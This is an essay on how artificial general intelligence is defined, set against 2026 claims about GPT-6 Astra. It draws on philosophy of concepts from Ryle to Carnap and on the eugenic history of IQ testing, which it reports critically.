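# The humanities and the definition of general intelligence, and the case against using the human mind as the standard for AGI

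## What do people mean by general intelligence and AGI?

General intelligence is competence across a wide range of tasks and situations, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that has it. Researchers contrast AGI with narrow AI, which does only one kind of task. A chess program can beat every human player and still be unable to draft a letter. They also distinguish AGI from superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. Companies, researchers and philosophers broadly agree on these distinctions, but they disagree about what a system must be able to do to count as AGI, and therefore about whether any existing system qualifies.

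The disagreement made the news on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Brockman believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The company did not adopt his view as its official position (Horne 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*).

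Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". In the same post he said that about 100,000 Nvidia processors were behind Astra, and promised 400,000 more. *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"* (Duprey, 2026) notes that on an earnings call on 26 August, Huang had said that the industry could already claim AGI for many tasks, and that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point". The post was his second declaration of the year. He made the first in March, when he pointed to the popularity of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*). Huang's commercial interest is a good reason not to treat his announcement as evidence, but it has no bearing on whether the announcement is true.

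The AGI Society, a research organisation with its own conference and journal, replied within the week with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The reply quotes Brockman's remark "I do think we're there" and notes that neither he nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. They had no standard test to cite, because "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Researchers instead compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test closer to ordinary office work. Neither benchmark has a rule for deciding from a score whether a model is generally intelligent. ARC Prize, whose ARC-AGI-3 benchmark Astra nearly completed in one of two test set-ups, warned against treating even a perfect score as proof of AGI.

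Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims made for AI, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage did propose a pass mark. They drew up ten very different tasks and said that succeeding at eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus cited the list in his answer to Huang. But Marcus and Brundage chose the threshold themselves, and someone who preferred six, or a different set of ten tasks, would need persuading.

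In its report, the society also asks which system the claim is about. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra had then formalised and checked it. The society pointed out that abilities spread over several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra. Someone who asks whether "AI" is now general may be combining the abilities of all of a company's models.

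In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing" for which people have their own definitions. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. That may be a fair forecast of how people will come to use the word, but it leaves open what their thresholds measure.

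### From a research community to company charters

Researchers were pursuing general intelligence decades before it was called AGI. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" for the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, whose organisers hoped to give machines the whole of human intelligence. By about 2000 the label also covered chess programs and spam filters. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why won't we call it AGI?") recounts how a group of researchers who wanted to return to the original ambition chose a new term. In 2001 they were planning a book and could not find a title. They rejected "Real AI", and nobody much liked "Synthetic Intelligence". Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and the group settled on it in 2002. The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 article on military automation and the risks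 of technology, but this went unnoticed until he pointed it out in one of the community's online discussions around 2005.

Ben Goertzel, one of the pioneers of this community, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase". Goertzel and his colleagues fully expected machines to pass the human level and keep improving, since they saw no reason to think human intelligence was the highest possible. "The human level is an arbitrary point," he says. The community that spread the term wanted to recover an aim that McCarthy's generation had set by reference to human beings, but saw the human level as only a stage along the way, and some of that tension remains in definitions of AGI.

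Companies then took over the term. Legg went on to co-found DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". 吴 (2026) points out in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would it take for AGI to have really arrived?") that this definition sets three conditions: the system must cover a broad range of work, do it better than people, and do it with a high degree of autonomy. It does not require consciousness, emotion or human-like thinking. Because the definition is limited to economically valuable work, it largely excludes much of what people use their intelligence for without being paid, such as bringing up children or settling a quarrel between friends.

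OpenAI has not kept to that wording. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans, which omits autonomy and economic value. A leaked agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, used another measure, the capacity to generate $100 billion in profit. The definition had financial consequences while contract terms depended on it, but they no longer do. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes Brockman calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring success. According to 吴, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had described the term as extremely ill-defined shortly before the launch.

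The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender regard this looseness as the point of the term. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of whoever offers them, and that the promise of AGI helps to attract public money and hold off regulation. OpenAI's several definitions fit this account quite well, but they show only that companies have had little reason to be precise. A precise definition may still be possible, just as there are still facts about how food is farmed even though sellers have stretched the words "organic" and "natural".

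### Breadth and level

Much of the confusion comes from mixing up how many things a system can do with how well it does them. Musser illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for everything else. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained mainly to predict text, and is the basis of current chatbots and agents. Early LLMs, by contrast with the calculator, would attempt almost anything a user could put into words, but they could barely hold a conversation. *Levels of AGI*, a framework from DeepMind researchers, therefore grades breadth and level of performance separately.

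Judged on breadth alone, AGI has already arrived, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay. They pointed out that the LLMs of the day could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas concedes to Musser that an LLM, like a chess engine, learns from one specific task. But he thinks predicting the next word is a special task, because doing it well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. The likeliest continuation of a sentence about Peru, for example, depends on facts about Peru. Once a model has mastered language, he argues, the range of requests a user can make is "open-ended". He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that any system that masters language also gains the broader capacity.

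This is false of human beings. People who have lost the ability to speak or to understand words through brain damage may still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that LLMs are built differently, with no clean separation between their linguistic and reasoning abilities. The brain-damage evidence therefore counts against his argument if general intelligence has to be organised as it is in people, but not otherwise.

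Hanna and Bender start from the same training task but reach the opposite conclusion, that a chatbot is proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. They count the tasks a system was trained on, while the other camp counts the tasks it can perform after training. By 2026, counting training tasks had become hard to defend as a measure of breadth. Fried lists a circuit board layout, a draft tax return and a 3D game among OpenAI's demonstrations of Astra, and calling all of that word prediction describes how the system was trained but not what it can do. OpenAI has staked its strategy on word prediction leading to this kind of breadth. Asked in April 2026 how far text models could go, Brockman told Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the question was settled: "it is going to go to AGI".

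Some doubters want something other than more breadth. Joscha Bach, another early figure in the AGI community, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet or use so much computing power on simple questions. He wants it to learn better from less, which a count of finished tasks does not measure. Goertzel has been using Astra and says that it lacks a creative spark and only does things he could do himself, though faster. But he is comparing it with a career AI researcher, and the same performance would be impressive compared with that of an adult picked at random.

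### Four ways a definition can refer to humans

The definitions of AGI from Bach, Goertzel and OpenAI's charter all rely on the human example at some point, but for different purposes. Definitions of AGI can be sorted by that purpose.

Some definitions require a machine to copy human mental processes. Copying them was an early hope of AI research. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1956 that human beings are "instances of certain kinds of very complicated machines", which suggested that engineers might build AI by reproducing the important parts of the brain. Under such a definition, a system that reached every right answer through processes wholly unlike a human's would still fail.

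A definition can instead require a system to match the human range of abilities, by any method. This takes a list of those abilities, such as memory, reasoning and perception, and psychologists have drawn up such lists. The AGI Society report includes psychometric testing, the kind that produces IQ scores, among its proposals, and DeepMind has divided cognition into ten dimensions for evaluation. A model that proves theorems but cannot remember yesterday's conversation would not meet this kind of definition, however much its mathematics improved.

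OpenAI's charter instead uses human performance as a threshold. The system must "outperform humans" at most paid work, and there are no separate requirements for memory or perception. The charter doesn't specify which humans, though the average adult, the competent professional and the world's best specialist would set very different thresholds.

These definitions all take human mental processes, human abilities or a human level of performance as the standard. The remaining option is to define intelligence without reference to humans. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test scores how well an agent adapts to a series of computer-generated environments. It is designed for agents of very different speeds and levels of ability, and its scale does not depend on human scores. The $100 billion profit measure also leaves out human abilities, but a company could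 meet it with a very lucrative narrow system, so avoiding the human standard does not by itself produce a good definition.

Definitions often mix these elements. TechSpot describes AGI as AI that performs a broad range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a human, which combines breadth ("broad range") with a threshold ("at least as well"). Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its conversation from a person's, is harder to place. It requires human-like behaviour but does not specify the processes behind it. The mixture matters in arguments about particular models, because an objection to one element may not apply to the others. Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues, for instance, have argued that AGI already exists, and whether they are right depends partly on which comparison with humans one accepts.

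Researchers can't use a benchmark to choose among these definitions, because whoever built it had already decided what to measure. Turing saw this difficulty in 1950. Brockman told Stratechery that Turing found "intelligent" too poorly defined to work with and replaced the question with an operational definition, one that names a procedure for checking. Turing's paper appeared in *Mind*, a philosophy journal, and the question he set aside is still a philosophical one. The other humanities are relevant to it too. Historians can trace what earlier societies counted as intelligence and what they used the idea for. Novelists and playwrights imagined artificial minds long before anyone could build one, and students of other cultures can check whether the abilities that English speakers group under one word belong together elsewhere. Psychology is a science, but it is also relevant because human-based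 definitions take their lists of abilities, and many of their tests, from it.

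## What kind of concept is intelligence?

The dispute over whether AGI has arrived could be like a dispute over whether a ring is gold. A jeweller can settle that one, because chemists have discovered what gold is and how to test for it. In that case, a definition of AGI can be wrong, and scientists should look for the right one. But the dispute could also be like one over whether someone is a good neighbour, which no such expert can settle and which may continue even after both sides agree on everything the neighbour ever did. In that case, better evidence about the models may do little to resolve it.

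### A property to be discovered

McCarthy's Dartmouth proposal treated intelligence rather like gold, as something definite that could be described. It rested on the conjecture that any feature of intelligence can "be so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". But the organisers were trying to raise money, and, as *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, they made no attempt to define intelligence.

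Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call the developed version of this view intelligence realism. Realists believe that one universal process makes a system intelligent, and that scientists can discover it and then rank systems by how closely they approximate it. An AGI would be a system that approximates it closely enough. On this view, a definition of AGI based on exam results or wages could admit systems that lack the process, just as a definition of gold based on colour would admit pyrite.

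Realism in this sense combines the claims that intelligence is real and that it is one thing. Intelligence could be real without being one thing, just as sight and hearing are both real but nobody looks for a single sense behind them. Opposing researchers, whom Oldenburg and colleagues call pluralists, think intelligence is a collection of capacities, each fitted to a particular body and environment, with no common measure.

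Pluralists cite the desert ant, which finds its way home across bare ground by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled. This method would fail in a forest, where landmarks work better. Realists reply that ants and humans are solving the same abstract problem, finding a good path under uncertainty, by different means. Pluralists answer that analysts have imposed this shared problem from outside, and that the ant is only doing what happened to help its ancestors survive. On navigation, the realists seem to have the better argument, since an ant that tracks distance and direction does appear to be solving the problem of how to get home. But realism requires a single process behind navigation, conversation and algebra, and showing that ants and humans share a problem is far from showing that such a process exists.

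These assumptions affect what researchers build and how they interpret results. A realist will combine scores from law, medicine and mathematics into one figure, assuming that all three draw on a common capacity, while a pluralist will report them separately. When performance improves smoothly as models grow, a realist sees progress towards general intelligence, whereas a pluralist sees improvement only on the benchmarks people happened to choose. When a model fails at planning, a realist looks for a missing component, while a pluralist suspects that the model's process is different in kind from human reasoning and that more training will not change this.

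Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate the contrast with *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* and an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. *Sparks*, written by Microsoft researchers in 2023, described OpenAI's GPT-4 as an early and incomplete AGI. Mitchell, writing in 2021, repeats a joke that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. The pairing is a little awkward because she had not seen GPT-4. It also makes the dispute look more purely philosophical than it is, since the claim that more training will not fix a weakness is a prediction that researchers can test. The Microsoft team treated GPT-4's weakness at long-term planning as an engineering problem, and OpenAI's demonstrations of Astra, which included a circuit board and a 3D game, suggest that much of it was. But nobody can test in the same way whether fixing a long series of failures produces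 one capacity or many.

### Intelligence as a word of appraisal

In 1949 the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* that people who look for a hidden process behind intelligent behaviour misunderstand what the word "intelligent" is for. He began with everyday adjectives such as "careful", "witty", "methodical" and "cunning". He distinguished stupidity from ignorance, since a person can be well informed and still silly. Ryle rejected the idea that acting intelligently means first considering the right rule in one's head and then acting on it. On this theory a chef would have to recite the recipe to himself before he could cook.

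Ryle objects that considering a rule is itself something a person can do intelligently or stupidly. A man about to rescue a swimmer would be silly to think of a cooking recipe. If every intelligent act needed an intelligent thought before it, that thought would need another before it, and nobody could ever start. So some acts must be intelligent because of how people do them, whatever came before. Ryle's example is a clown who trips and tumbles as a clumsy man does, but on purpose, after rehearsal and at the right moment. The difference lies in the clown's skill, not in a second, invisible performance that accompanies the fall. His skill is a disposition, which means it concerns what he would do if, say, the children stopped laughing. In *Gilbert Ryle's adverbialism*, Jackson names her reading of Ryle after this emphasis on the manner of an action.

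For Ryle, an intelligent performer applies standards as well as meeting them, and so is ready to correct mistakes, build on successes and learn from others. Getting the right results is not enough. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a circus seal may perform its tricks flawlessly, but people call neither of them intelligent. Observers can check for this readiness from outside. A coding agent that runs its program, reads the error message and repairs the faulty line meets at least part of the requirement. Someone who objects that the agent is only predicting words is asking for a hidden mental process behind the performance, which Ryle thought unnecessary. Ryle might have resisted the example, since he credited the seal's tricks to its trainers, but it is harder to credit trainers for something they could not do themselves.

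Tim Crane, a philosopher of mind at Central European University in Vienna, argues that "intelligent" is an evaluative concept, like "moral" or "rational". In his view, people use it to judge how well someone has done something cognitive, not to name an ingredient of thought. He reasons in an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, that because people can think unintelligently, thinking must be distinct from thinking intelligently, just as acting is distinct from acting morally.

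People also apply the word "intelligence" very widely. Someone who is poor at logic may have a sharp insight into other people, and calling that emotional intelligence is a judgment that depends on context, with no deep psychological nature behind it. Those who reserve the word for performance on IQ tests have made "a narrow stipulation". Crane allows that there are real questions about which cognitive capacities human beings have, but he thinks there is no further question about the nature of intelligence. He concludes that there is no single scale with the philosopher David Chalmers at the top and a bacterium at the bottom. He also denies that there is any such thing as superintelligence, or as the singularity, the runaway growth in machine intelligence that some theorists expect.

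Crane also doubts that AI systems have minds, but this argument doesn't depend on that doubt. If the argument succeeds, researchers who hope to find the general form of intelligence and then program it are looking for something that doesn't exist. Saying that AGI has arrived would also be a value judgment, more like calling a school good than identifying a metal as gold.

### Can anyone measure an appraisal?

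Crane's premises are plausible, but they do not support all his conclusions. For example, calling someone a good athlete is an appraisal, and nobody expects to find a hidden essence of athleticism, yet officials time races to the hundredth of a second. People can often compare athletes overall, too. A woman who runs, swims and lifts better than her brother is the better athlete, however important anyone thinks each sport is. Similarly, doctors measure blood pressure and kidney function, and they can call one patient healthier than another when she does better on every measure.

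If a sister runs faster and her brother lifts more, it is unclear which of them is more athletic. *What is intelligence?* (Vastola, 2025) quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who asks readers to imagine an "athletic quotient", a single number such that the Olympian with the highest would win gold in every sport. No such number exists, but officials do give decathletes a single score by converting their ten performances into points and adding them up. In 1984 Daley Thompson won the Olympic decathlon with a score that equalled Jürgen Hingsen's world record. The following year officials introduced new conversion tables, which gave Thompson's performances more points than Hingsen's and made Thompson the sole record holder. Neither man's times and distances had changed, so the ranking depended partly on the tables.

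An overall score for intelligence would have the same weakness. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) makes a more modest complaint than Crane's: the assumption that intelligence comes in quantities "has never been earned". Anyone who offers a single score does need to justify its weights, and psychology attempts to do this for human beings with the g factor, a statistical summary of what people's mental test scores have in common.

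Superintelligence, however, doesn't require a single overall score. A system could qualify by outperforming humans in every domain. Believers in a singularity can likewise restate their argument in terms of skill at AI research, which is one activity. Crane could reply that someone still has to decide what counts as a domain, and could change the result by dividing chess into a thousand of them. That choice matters in close cases, but it would make little difference to a system that was far ahead on every sensible list of domains.

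The philosopher Devin Sanchez Curry also builds on Ryle, but he keeps appraisal and comparison together. According to *Street Smarts* (Curry, 2021), to be intelligent is to be comparatively good at solving intellectual problems that an interpreter thinks worth solving. The choice of problems depends on values, but who solves more of them is largely a matter of fact. This is also a reply to Aeon's *Why intelligence exists only in the eye of the beholder*, which likens intelligence to beauty and concludes that the search for AGI misses the point, because beholders may choose which problems matter but don't decide whether a proof is valid. Curry's later *IQ tests are back and as dangerous as ever* accepts that the tests are good measures of one variety of intelligence, which he calls acuity, but says that they do not measure prudence or wisdom at all.

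A definition of AGI can be both evaluative and testable. An army can test recruits' fitness by setting a minimum for each of several exercises, without a theory of fitness or a single scale. Marcus and Brundage's pass mark of eight tasks out of ten is roughly this kind of standard. The army can defend its choice of exercises by pointing to what soldiers have to do, but a choice of tasks for AGI is harder to defend because it is much less clear what an AGI has to do.

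### Blurred edges and lasting disputes

Perhaps it is a mistake to want a fixed list of requirements for intelligence. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked readers to look for something common to all games. Chess and tennis have winners, but a child throwing a ball against a wall does not win anything, and the card game patience has no opponent. He found only overlapping similarities, like those within a family, where some members share a nose and others a walk. *Wittgenstein's Family Resemblance Clustering Algorithm* (2026) lists intelligence and the emotions among the mental categories that philosophers have analysed in this way.

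If AGI is a family-resemblance concept, lacking one feature, such as long-term memory, a body or Goertzel's creative spark, is not enough to rule a system out. The concept can have clear cases (human beings are the usual example) without a sharp border, and a system near the border may be neither definitely in nor definitely out. The weakness of the idea is that anything resembles anything else in some respect. Vastola treats intelligence as a matter of degree and accepts that even single cells are then intelligent to some extent. Oldenburg and colleagues see a similar danger for pluralism, because if every strategy that helps a creature survive is intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything. Someone has to decide which resemblances matter, and people with different purposes will decide differently.

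Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that some disputes about the meaning of a term never end, even when no one is confused or dishonest. People who argue about whether a picture is in oils or tempera agree on what those words mean, but people who argue about whether it is a work of art often disagree about what "work of art" means, and each side can give respectable reasons for its use of the term.

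Gallie explains this with an imaginary sport, something like skittles. It has no points and no judges, and the champions are whichever team plays the game best. One team relies on speed, another on direction, others on swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call it the true champions. He lists seven conditions that a concept must meet to work in this way:

1. It credits someone with a valued achievement.
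2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders.
4. Changing circumstances can alter what counts as achieving it, in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others contest its use, and has some grasp of their criteria.
6. All sides trace their use back to an exemplar whose authority they accept.
7. Their rivalry plausibly helps to sustain or improve what the exemplar achieved.

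AGI easily meets the first five conditions. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds several of these features in "intelligence" as well, but leaves open whether the parties share an exemplar. This matters because Gallie added the exemplar to help separate contested concepts from merely confused ones. Without a shared exemplar, the fast bowlers and the straight bowlers may be playing different games under one name. Aguilera Briones comes close to saying this about AGI. On this account, DeepMind's levels, a definition based on the psychologists' map of human abilities, and François Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system acquires new skills are "three quantities" rather than estimates of the same thing.

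Using sources from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones also checked which families of definition support the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on task performance supported it, but those based on levels of capability, psychological testing or learning efficiency did not. The claim could not be judged under economic definitions without data on how much labour AI had replaced. One person chose the definitions and did the scoring, and the models have improved since, so the individual verdicts carry little weight. Still, such large differences would be hard to explain if all these definitions were attempts to measure one thing.

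If Gallie's description fits AGI, a better model will not end the argument, though the rivals may keep improving their tests as they argue. If the term is merely confused, a simpler remedy is to use more than one word.

### Making a concept for a purpose

Joseph Chen (2026) recounts in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that Rudolf Carnap noticed rival theorists using "probability" for two different things: how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and how often something happens in the long run. Carnap thought that no broader concept covered both, and that people who failed to say which they meant would run into difficulties.

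Carnap's method of explication replaces an inexact everyday concept with an exact one. He held that the result is never strictly right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory. The new concept should be exact, and similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses. It should also be fruitful, by which Carnap meant useful for stating general laws, and as simple as the other requirements permit. Zoologists did something like this to "fish", which once covered whales and seals. Their concept departs from the older usage, but it allows many more true generalizations about the animals it covers.

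The requirements help to show what is wrong with the $100 billion profit measure, which is exact and simple but bears little similarity to what people mean by intelligence. Chen illustrates the same problem with an even plainer example, a definition of intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres.

Carnap's criteria do not lead everyone to the same definition, though. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, applied four very similar criteria and arrived at "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Chen applied Carnap's and arrived at the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from the predictions. Chen believes that this can end the long debate about the intelligence of AI, which seems optimistic. Vastola imagines an enormous book that contains the best response to every possible situation, and calls it obviously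 intelligent. Under Wang's definition the book would have no intelligence, because it never lacks knowledge and never adapts. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang warns that the criteria often conflict and that it is unwise to stress any one of them too much.

Philosophers now call the wider practice of assessing and redesigning concepts conceptual engineering. The standard objection, which P. F. Strawson made to Carnap, is that redesigning a concept changes the subject. Someone who asks whether a machine is intelligent does not want an answer about some other property with the same name. The objection is fair when a company redefines AGI and then announces that it has built it. It is weaker when people say what their new concept is for. A safety regulator may want to pick out systems that can do dangerous things without help, while a labour economist wants to know which jobs people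 will lose. One definition may not serve both, and they would lose little by having two.

Definitions of AGI seem most reasonably understood as attempts to construct a more exact concept than the ordinary one. In ordinary speech, "intelligent" is a term of appraisal without sharp boundaries, much as Ryle and Wittgenstein would lead one to expect, so anyone who needs a test has to construct something more precise. Realists could still be right that a single process underlies intelligence, but they would have to find that process to show it, and regulators and economists cannot put off their decisions until then.

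### Does AGI have to wait for philosophy?

The physicist David Deutsch makes the strongest claim for philosophy. In his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*, he argued that AGI must be possible because the laws of physics allow a computer to simulate any physical process, including those in a brain. He thinks researchers lack a theory of how minds create new explanations. Like the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people guess at explanations and then criticise their guesses, rather than deriving explanations from data. Nobody can specify in advance what a new explanation will contain, so in his view programmers cannot define AGI by its outputs and have to understand the process first. He compared expecting AGI to emerge without that understanding to expecting skyscrapers to fly if we build them tall enough. Understanding the process, he thinks, requires an advance in the philosophy of knowledge.

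One objection is that philosophers have long worked on the theory of knowledge and still disagree. Deutsch needs only one correct theory, not a consensus, but engineers would have to know which theory to follow. A more serious objection is that engineers have achieved so much without one. Evolution produced human minds with no such theory to guide it. Training also improves a system step by step without anyone understanding the result, and it produced the OpenAI model that found the Navier–Stokes proof. Deutsch could answer that proving a given statement falls short of inventing a new explanation. Perhaps it does, but a reader of his essay would not have expected even the proof to come before a correct theory of knowledge.

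The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, whose talk Vastola describes, uses the Wright brothers to argue that engineers can make progress without a definition. Between 1903 and 1905 the brothers' flights grew from hundreds of feet to tens of miles, while people quibbled over whether the machines could "really" fly. The brothers never needed to define flying, and a definition probably wouldn't have helped them. The analogy is a good answer to anyone who denies that AI models are improving, but it is less convincing as a reason to do without a definition of AGI, because everyone agreed on how to measure the Wrights' progress, in feet and minutes. Vastola accepts the analogy but still thinks a working definition is worth having, because it clarifies what people are looking for and what they care about.

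The history of temperature, which the philosopher Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), is a better guide because the concept and the instrument developed together. To check a thermometer, early investigators needed to know the true temperature, which they could learn only from a thermometer they already trusted. They started from the sensations of hot and cold, and from simple devices that showed which of two things was hotter but gave no numbers. These devices agreed with the senses well enough for investigators to place some trust in them and then use them to correct the senses.

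Next they needed fixed points, such as the boiling point of water, and found that water boils at somewhat different temperatures in different vessels. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agreed at the fixed points still disagreed in between. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested which types of thermometer agreed best with others of the same type, and came to prefer air thermometers. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, who had worked in Regnault's laboratory, then defined temperature without reference to any particular substance. Physicists could use the new definition to correct the instruments they had relied on to reach it.

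By this analogy, researchers can use benchmarks before they have a finished definition of intelligence, so long as they expect to revise both. Brock quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test" and called this a narrow definition but the only point of departure. The first makers of heat instruments were in much the same position, but their success doesn't guarantee similar success with intelligence. Improved thermometers of different kinds came to agree, which was evidence that they were all responding to one quantity. Tests of general intelligence may never agree, which would give the pluralists a good argument. Companies also raise money on claims about general intelligence, a commercial pressure that early research on heat didn't face. Even the study of heat had to replace one rough idea with two exact ones, because earlier writers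 had often confused temperature with the amount of heat in a body.

Vagueness about AGI did little harm while AGI was a long way off. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared the situation to driving to the Bay Area. "The Bay Area" is an exact enough destination for someone leaving New York, but an hour from the coast the driver has to know whether she is going to San Francisco, Oakland or San Jose, and passengers who had agreed until then may start to argue about whether they have arrived. Similarly, in 2010 a researcher who wanted a machine that learned like a child and another who wanted one that could do any office job could both say they were working towards AGI. They had little reason to notice that they disagreed, because no system came close to meeting either definition. A model can now satisfy one definition and fail another, so the disagreement affects what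 researchers say about real systems.

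## What do history, literature and the study of other cultures add?

People who define AGI usually assume that intelligence can be measured and that one mind can have more of it than another. These assumptions have a history, even though they feel like common sense, and some of the people who spread them had aims beyond describing how minds work.

### How intelligence became a number

Before the nineteenth century, English speakers described able people with words such as "genius", "talent" and "wit". The historian David Brydan explains in Moore's *A History of Intelligence with David Brydan* that these words also carried ideas about character, temperament or spirituality. By the end of the century, they were being replaced by a narrower idea of intelligence as a single measurable quality, centred on skills such as verbal and numerical reasoning, that some individuals and groups supposedly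 had more of than others.

The belief that mental ability gives someone a right to rule is much older. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, finds it in Aristotle, who held that a person without reason is a slave by nature. In Cave's account, this view became less influential for most of two thousand years, because Christians valued piety above cleverness and monarchs claimed to rule by birth or by God's will. It returned when republicans wanted talent to replace birth, and when European empires needed to justify conquest. Scientists looked for numbers to support the supposed superiority of white people. They first measured skulls, on the theory that a bigger skull held a better mind, but the results did not support this.

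In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), the English scientist Francis Galton counted the eminent relatives of judges, statesmen and other distinguished men. He found that close relatives were eminent more often than distant ones, and concluded that people inherit their ability. But a judge's son also inherited money and social connections, and Galton did too little to rule these out as the explanation. He later coined the word "eugenics" for improving human stock through breeding, and wanted to discourage poor people from having children.

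The first test resembling a modern IQ test was a rough way of finding children who were struggling, but it developed into a scale for ranking everybody. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet put together a series of short, varied tasks to pick out schoolchildren who needed special teaching. He later compared each child with the average performance at different ages, which gave the child a "mental age". The German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age, and Lewis Terman of Stanford University multiplied the result by 100. A ten-year-old who performed like an average twelve-year-old therefore had an IQ of 120.

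Terman published his version of Binet's test in 1916. Like several other leading American testers, he belonged to the eugenics movement. He predicted that research would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". During the First World War psychologists tested 1.75 million US Army recruits. In 1923 Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results to rank "Nordic" people above southern Europeans and black Americans. He then created the first SAT, the American college entrance test, and later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial difference was baseless. Officials also used test scores to help decide who could have children. In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman who had scored a mental age of nine on Terman's test.

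### Gould and his critics

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made this history famous in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). In a summary that Cave quotes, Gould accused the testers of treating intelligence as a single entity inside the brain, giving each person one number for it and using the numbers to rank people's worth. According to Gould, they did this "invariably to find" that oppressed groups deserved their position.

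Critics have attacked several parts of the book, including Gould's analysis of measurements by Samuel Morton, a nineteenth-century American who collected skulls. Morton measured the skulls by filling them first with seed and later with lead shot, and the switch raised his average for African skulls more than for others. Gould suspected that Morton had unconsciously packed the seed too loosely in African skulls. In 2011 the anthropologist Jason Lewis and colleagues remeasured about half the collection, found Morton's figures largely accurate and said that Gould was the biased one. The philosopher Michael Weisberg replied in 2014 that they had checked the shot measurements, which Gould had accepted, and so had not explained why the seed measurements differed.

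Scholars also dispute whether intelligence testing contributed to the 1924 law that restricted immigration to the United States. Gould gave the army tests some of the responsibility, and Cave says much the same of Brigham's book. But the psychologists Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein reported in 1983 that Congress had paid almost no attention to intelligence tests when it debated the law. Psychologists also objected to Gould's treatment of factor analysis, the statistical method behind the g factor.

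These objections weaken Gould's case about Morton and immigration, but they do not affect the prediction Terman published in 1916 or the ranking Brigham published in 1923, both of which anyone can look up.

### Does a bad origin discredit a concept?

Even if Gould was right about the testers' motives, intelligence could still be real and the tests could still measure it. Philosophers call concluding that an idea is false only because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. Galton also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, largely through his work on heredity, and medical researchers now use it without sharing his opinions.

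The history of some concepts does discredit them, though. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright coined the term "drapetomania" for a supposed disease that made slaves run away. The diagnosis depended on the assumption that slaves ought to stay, and once doctors dropped that assumption, they had nothing left to diagnose. Correlation is different because people can check that it works, whatever they think of Galton.

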